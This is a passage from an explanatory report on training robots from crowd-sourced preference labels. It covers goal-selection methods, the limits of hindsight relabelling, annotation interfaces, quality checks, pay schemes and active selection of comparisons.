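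GEAR learned from all four, and non-expert labels did not make it perform worse. But annotators were judging which of two points was closer to a goal on a simple floor plan, and robotics expertise helps little with that. It might help more in judging which of two grasps is closer to holding a cup securely.

### Does bad feedback only cost time?

Part of the claim follows from the design, because the loss that trains the policy doesn't include anyone's answers, and the answers don't change the goal the designer set. If the crowd mistakes the microwave for the cabinet, the robot may spend a lot of time at the microwave, but opening it doesn't become the objective.

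The robot still has to find the goal, which can take a very long time. Suppose a task has ten stages, and random exploration from the latest stage finds the next one 10% of the time. If the selector sends the robot to the latest stage on 67% of attempts, the robot needs about 15 attempts per stage, or 150 in all, which takes two and a half hours at 60 attempts an hour. If worthless labels make the system choose evenly among 1,000 visited states, only one of which is at the latest stage, the robot needs about 100,000 attempts. That would take ten weeks of nonstop practice, and a real robot would probably wear out or its owners would give up before then.

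Consistently wrong labels can be worse than no labels. If annotators always mistake a dead end for progress, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps pushing the estimated distances for the dead end and the right path further apart as labels come in. At a gap of 10 and α = 1, the system sends the robot to the dead end about 22,000 times for every time it chooses the right path. Torne and colleagues added only random noise, so their tests don't cover this case. One safeguard would be to ignore the selector on one attempt in ten and pick a visited state at random. The search would then take at most about ten times as long as one with no guidance, however bad the labels.

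Besides wasting time, a selector trained on bad labels could repeatedly send a robot back to somewhere dangerous, such as the top of the stairs. Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration among GEAR's limitations.

Even when the robot finds the goal, relabelling may not teach it the best way to get there. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the policy that best imitates the relabelled recordings is also the best at reaching goals. Their proof assumes that the recordings cover every possibility and that every action has a predictable result, but real robots slip and drop things.

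Suppose a robot at a junction has to go to the left or the right room, but 20% of the time its wheels slip and it ends up in the room it turned away from. The best policy always turns towards the goal and succeeds 80% of the time. If both goals are equally common, the robot turns left and reaches the left room in 40% of all attempts, and turns right but slips into the left room in another 10%. Relabelling treats both as correct ways to reach the left room. A policy that imitates these attempts turns left only 80% of the time when the left room is the goal, and its success rate falls to 68%.

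Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, prove that this kind of training can make a policy worse, and that further rounds can make it worse still. This happens because relabelling pools actions that the robot took in pursuit of different goals, which is harmful when those goals call for different actions in the same place. More data or a larger network doesn't solve this problem. Eysenbach and colleagues propose a simple change to the method that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

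In experiments reported in *GCHR* (2025), methods that learned only by imitating their own recordings were highly sensitive to random noise in the robot's actions on a simulated pushing task. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) concludes that imitation works best as a supplement to learning the long-term value of actions. According to *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), plain relabelling, which treats the outcome the robot reached as its goal, also wastes information because it ignores that the robot missed its original goal.

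These problems would exist even if every label were correct, but they weaken the argument that HuGE's policy learning makes up for any annotator errors. The labels can also affect the robot's route. If a poor selector leads the robot through a detour on most of its recorded journeys, the policy imitates those journeys. Ghosh and colleagues' objective counts only whether the robot has reached the goal by the end of the episode, so it doesn't favor shorter routes. With enough varied practice the robot may find a better route, but the method doesn't ensure that the robot will use it.

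### Other ways to guide without redefining the task

Some of these weaknesses come from imitation, not from using feedback as a guide. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guide but lets the robot learn from a reward. An annotator suggests how to improve an action, such as "more to the left", and a network learns to make similar corrections. The network adjusts the robot's actions in every second episode and stops after a set number of episodes. The reward stays the same throughout. In a navigation task, a simulated four-legged robot received 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

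Without guidance, the robot learned hardly anything from such rare rewards. With 350 to 500 corrections it learned the task, using almost ten times fewer labels than with simple good-or-bad ratings. Demonstrations were even more efficient, with only 50 to 100 needed. In a simulated game of billiards, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the practice needed by about a third. A program supplied the feedback in these tests, but Schiavi and colleagues also trained a policy with human feedback and used it on a real robot.

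Another option is to add people's estimates to the reward in a form that can't change which policy is best. In potential-based shaping, each state has a score Φ, and a step from s to s′ earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back loses it again. If Φ counts as zero at the end of an episode, the discounted bonuses always add up to −Φ(start), whatever the robot did in between. The robot therefore can't profit from the bonuses themselves, only from finishing the task, for which it needs a separate reward. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, apply this to rankings from language models that make mistakes. They show that inconsistent rankings lead to uninformative rewards, so the robot loses some guidance but doesn't get a strong push in the wrong direction. That protection doesn't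 extend to consistent mistakes, which could still mislead the robot for a long time.

Some other systems separate guidance from the objective less clearly. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov, 2025) has a vision-language model compare states and gives each candidate goal a chess-style rating, so a single wrong answer has little effect. The agent then tries to get as close as possible to the top-rated state. The ratings therefore determine the objective, and a consistent mistake could make the agent pursue the wrong state.

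*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its reward from a model that compares two images of the scene and estimates how much progress the robot has made. People instead help with exploration, for example by guiding the robot directly. On four real tasks, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes, and human help made learning 50% more efficient. Human mistakes mainly affect exploration in this setup, while the model's mistakes directly affect the reward.

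### What an end state leaves out

HuGE and GEAR need a task that the designer can define by its final state, such as opening a cabinet or stacking blocks. They don't suit a backflip, which starts and ends with the robot standing on the ground, or walking, which has no final state. They also need a way to tell whether the robot has reached the goal. If the system judges this from a camera image, a hand held in front of an object could look like a grasp, as it did to OpenAI's annotators.

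The final state also doesn't specify how the robot should get there. When a robot hands someone a cup, the result is the same whether the motion was fast or gentle. The final state also wouldn't show how hard a care robot pressed while scratching an itch. A designer could add some of this to the goal, for instance by requiring that the cup is still full, but much of what people care about happens while the robot is moving.

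For the same reason, these methods avoid disagreement about style without resolving it. Annotators who want a fast robot and annotators who want a gentle one can agree on which of two states is closer to the goal, because nobody asks them about speed. Once the robot can complete the task, a crowd could judge how it moves, but those judgements would shape its behaviour only if they became part of its objective.

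## How should labels be collected from a crowd?

Most of the methods so far take the labels as given, but a project that gathers its own labels can prevent some errors before they reach the learner. Much of the evidence on how to do this comes from Uni-RLHF, an annotation platform that Yuan and colleagues built and tested on a paid crowd. About 100 workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, answered some 62,000 questions about 30 datasets of simulated robots, cars and video games. None of the workers had experience of robotics or reinforcement learning research.

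### What to ask

In most questions, workers compared clips lasting two to four seconds and answered "left", "right" or "equal". The instructions also let them choose "equal" when they couldn't decide, so the data mix real ties with false ones. When the true reward gap is 3 and the model estimates it correctly, a false tie pulls the estimate away about half as strongly as a reversed label. The 2017 system by Christiano and colleagues offered both a tie and a "can't tell" button, which is safer.

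Yuan and colleagues wrote the instructions as ranked rules. A walking robot that is about to fall loses to one that walks normally, even if the falling robot has travelled further. If both are steady, the one that covers more distance wins. For cars, reaching the finish and avoiding collisions come first, followed by speed. Workers could call two cars equal if their speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. Nobody can judge such a small difference from a three-second clip unless the screen shows the speeds. Workers had to play video games for at least ten minutes before judging them.

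Rules like these help people agree because they settle in advance what the crowd might have disagreed about. They are suitable when the goal is to measure a known criterion cheaply, but not when it is to find out how people would like the robot to move.

The platform also supports other kinds of question. In two simulated mazes, annotators marked when the agent made an important move or turn, and a network learned to predict these moments for use as subgoals. The policy's score rose from 60 to 132 in the smaller maze and from 97 to 151 in the larger one, but with three runs each, the second difference could be due to chance.

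### Helping people see the difference

Complete attempts at a task are harder to compare than short clips. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) interviewed 12 people who had each compared 36 pairs of recordings of a simulated arm moving a can into a bin. Participants took about 26 seconds per pair, compared with three to five seconds for the short clips in the 2017 experiments. One participant treated knocking a can over as a serious fault until the robot picked up a fallen can, then changed the criterion, which made the earlier and later labels inconsistent. Another missed a can bumping the table, and one called the work "incredibly tedious".

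FARPLS is a web interface designed around these problems:

- Order. The software groups recordings by measures of safety, efficiency and quality. It starts with pairs from groups that the annotator hasn't seen, so people learn the range of behaviour before they judge close pairs.
- Key moments. Buttons jump to collisions, the pick-up and the release.
- Unusual values. Charts show the measure on which each recording is most unusual, which may be one that video hides, such as contact force.
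- Repeats. About every ten pairs, the system shows an earlier pair again. It praises the annotator for giving the same answer and suggests a rest after a different one.

In one study, 42 people each labelled 105 pairs with either FARPLS or a conventional interface. Those who used FARPLS were significantly more consistent, settled on criteria more easily and noticed more details, without a significant increase in mental effort. But they took significantly longer, so a paid crowd would cost more per label.

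Consistent labels can still be wrong. A chart that draws attention to the length of the robot's path may lead all the annotators to give path length too much weight, and more labels wouldn't correct that error. The charts also depend on measurements that are directly available in a simulator but require sensors on a real robot.

### Examples, check questions and filters

To test their instructions, Yuan and colleagues used a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. The researchers labelled 300 clips themselves. Five crowd annotators then labelled 100 clips each under three conditions:

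1. They saw only the task description.
2. They also saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained.
3. The project also filtered their labels.

Agreement with the researchers improved significantly at each step and reached 98% in the last condition. If the same people went through the conditions in that order, practice may explain part of the improvement.

The filter compared workers' answers with a small set of expert labels and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. The researchers also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the task description where people had misunderstood it. The 98% is partly a result of selection, because the project removed work that disagreed with the experts before measuring agreement with them. Such filtering does little harm when the rules define a right answer. But in the cup example, a filter based on experts who like fast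 motions would discard the answers of everyone who prefers gentle ones.

Balsells and colleagues screened the Mechanical Turk workers who labelled GEAR's simulated four-room task. Each set of 12 questions included four from a control task with known answers. Workers passed if they answered every question and did no worse than one wrong answer and one "I don't know". They also needed the platform's Masters qualification, which depends on a good record of accepted work. The screening rejected 12 of 78 workers, and the other 66 supplied 445 labels within four hours.

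Four questions can catch only some careless workers. The table shows how often annotators would pass if they never chose "I don't know".

| Annotator's accuracy | Pass rate with 4 checks, 1 error allowed | Pass rate with 8 checks, 2 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 31% | 14% |
| 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% |

A guesser who answers "I don't know" to one question can get one of the other three wrong and still pass, so they pass half the time. If all 12 rejected workers were guessing on every question and no careful worker failed, about five more guessers probably passed. Combining the checks from two sets would catch more guessers without rejecting more good workers. But a worker can understand the control task and still misread the main task, so some checks should come from the main task.

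### Do crowd labels train good policies?

Yuan and colleagues trained policies on fixed recordings using crowd labels, labels from a program that applied the benchmark reward, or the hand-designed reward itself. They did not compare filtered with unfiltered labels, so the experiments do not show how much the filters helped the policies. The table gives average benchmark scores, and success rates for driving. IQL and TD3BC are standard algorithms for learning from fixed recordings.

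| Tasks | Algorithm and reward model | Hand-designed reward | Program's labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking datasets | IQL, basic | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Six mazes | IQL, basic | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Nine robot-hand datasets | IQL, basic | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Three driving tasks | IQL | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Nine walking datasets | TD3BC, basic | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |
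| Nine walking datasets | TD3BC, transformer | 76.5 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the crowd's labels were nearly as good as the program's on the robot tasks and better on driving. With TD3BC and a basic reward model, scores on the walking tasks were 23 points lower with the crowd's labels than with the program's. A transformer reward model, which can give some moments in a clip more weight than others, did better with the crowd's labels than with the program's. How much crowd labels hurt performance depends heavily on the learner, so a project that tests only one learner could draw the wrong conclusion about its annotators.

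The clearest success was on the left-turn task. The policy trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for one trained on a hand-designed reward that the researchers had revised several times. In one example, the crowd-trained car waited behind a stopped vehicle, while the car trained on the hand-designed reward drove into it. All these results are averages of three runs.

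### What to pay for

Balsells and colleagues paid $0.50 for a set of 12 questions that took about two minutes, which works out to roughly $15 an hour. Before any platform fees, each usable label cost about 7 cents, or 9 cents if the rejected workers were also paid, so 2,000 usable labels would cost less than $200.

A flat fee gives workers a reason to hurry, because someone who clicks without looking earns the same in less time. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how to detect and discourage this among people who compare answers from language models. In their model, an annotator considers a share η of the questions carefully and guesses the rest. Experts usually check for this by inspecting some of the labels, but careful people often disagree on close comparisons. On three of the paper's four datasets, even an ideal inspection would need 100 to 500 labels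 from each annotator to tell careful from careless work.

They propose asking the same person some questions twice. In their model, the chance of getting the same answer is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for some inconsistency even in careful work. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats an answer 95% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of questions does so 86% of the time. This assumes that the annotator treats both showings of a question with the same care. If attention lapses independently each time, the second figure falls to 79%, which makes carelessness easier to detect.

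Repeated questions don't catch every unreliable annotator. Someone who always clicks the left clip is perfectly consistent unless the system swaps the sides, and someone who has misread the instructions may be consistent too. A small number of repeats also gives only a rough estimate of one person's consistency. With about ten repeats per person, as in FARPLS, a consistency rate of 80% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. That is precise enough for suggesting that an annotator take a break, but not for deciding whose labels to discard.

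A project can also tie pay to the results of such checks. Liu and colleagues compare a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. They judge each scheme by how far it falls short of the result the project would get if it could observe quality directly. If annotators can vary their care gradually, this shortfall shrinks faster with proportional pay as the number of checks grows. Going from 25 to 100 checked labels cuts it by a factor of about 4 with proportional pay and about 2.4 with the threshold bonus. In earlier theory, which allowed annotators only a few fixed levels of effort, the threshold bonus did better. The better scheme for a real crowd depends on how its workers respond to pay.

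### The same question or a new one?

Suppose a project can afford 3,000 labels and each annotator independently reverses the right answer 30% of the time. It could ask 3,000 different questions once each, or ask 1,000 questions three times each and take a majority vote. By the earlier (1 − 2ε)² rule for close pairs, the first option is worth more. Each single label is worth 0.16 of a clean one, so 3,000 of them are worth 480 clean labels. Majority voting lowers the flip rate to 21.6%, which makes each vote worth 0.323 of a clean label, but the 1,000 votes together are worth only 323.

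| Flip rate of each annotator | Accuracy of a vote of three | Value per label, new questions | Value per label, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 78% | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 40% | 65% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Asking new questions is better than repeating old ones at every error rate. The advantage is largest when annotators are accurate, because a third opinion adds little to two that are probably right. Recording whether a vote was 3–0 or 2–1 helps slightly, raising the value at a 30% flip rate from 0.11 to 0.12. The comparison assumes that the learner can cope with errors in single labels. Repetition makes more sense if the learner fails at high error rates, as RIME did at 40%, or if the robot has produced only a few clips worth judging.

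The two choices partly overlap when people rank finished policies, as in RoboArena's 612 comparisons, because each new pair of clips from the same two policies is also another vote on which policy is better.

Repeating some questions also helps measure the crowd's reliability. If the project sends 100 of its questions to three people each and asks the other 2,700 once, it loses only about 3% of the information and can estimate the agreement rate with a standard error of about three percentage points. If that rate is 58%, as expected, the estimated flip rate is between roughly 26% and 35%, provided that annotators are equally reliable, make independent errors and want the same thing. Many methods also need such shared questions to estimate each annotator's reliability.

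Using both kinds of repeat helps to test the last assumption. If people give the same answer twice 95% of the time but agree with each other only 65% of the time, carelessness can't explain most of the disagreement. The project team should then ask people for their reasons before filtering anyone out.

### Should the model choose the questions?

A learner can choose the comparisons that are likely to teach it most. One popular rule, expected information gain, favours pairs on which plausible reward models make confident but conflicting predictions. If half of the models give A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, a reliable answer provides about 0.53 bits of information on average. If every model gives A a 50% chance, the answer provides no information, even though the average prediction is the same in both cases.

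Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested choosing questions by information gain with five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. They used 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions each. A program supplied the labels, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. For three of the five methods, the reward model learned significantly faster than when questions were chosen at random.

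On Uni-RLHF's crowd labels, none of the five did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the crowd's answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the crowd's labels mix different preferences, while their method is designed to learn from one person. Labelling errors could also hide the benefit of choosing questions. With 30% of labels flipped, the answer in the example above gives only 0.08 bits of information, and 60 answers may be too few to show a difference.

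Yuan and colleagues had reported the opposite. With 100 new crowd labels on a Hopper dataset, choosing pairs on which reward models disagreed raised the policy's score from 43 to 63. That result comes from three runs on one dataset. They also report a gain in a maze, but two of the three scores in that comparison exactly match scores the paper gives for other experiments, including the spread. It is therefore safer to set the maze result aside.

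The two papers also measured different things. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted people's answers. In their tests with simulated labels, reward models that differed clearly on this measure led to policies of similar quality. For now, random questions are a reasonable default for a crowd. A project that lets the model choose questions should still ask some random ones, because error rates on the chosen pairs may not apply to the rest of the robot's behaviour.

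### When a machine answers

A vision-language model can label clips at any hour and doesn't get bored. In TREND's tests, up to half of Gemini-1.5-Flash's labels were wrong, but current models are much stronger, so that error rate is probably out of date. A project can measure a newer model's error rate by giving the model the same check questions as human workers.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy gives the same answer, a vote among them is no more accurate than a single copy. Even a better model would misjudge how hard a robot pressed if the video didn't show it.

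The same thing can happen unnoticed in a human crowd if workers pass the clips to an AI tool. A good tool would pass the check questions and could label repeated clips very consistently. If several workers used the same tool, they would also agree unusually often, and methods that infer reliability from agreement would rate them as the most reliable. Unusually high agreement between workers, especially on clips that others find hard, is therefore a reason to check their labels more closely.

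Using a model openly avoids this problem. A project could have a model label the clear pairs, send close or partly hidden ones to people, and record the source of every label. It should also send people a random sample of the clear pairs, since a model can give a wrong label with high confidence.
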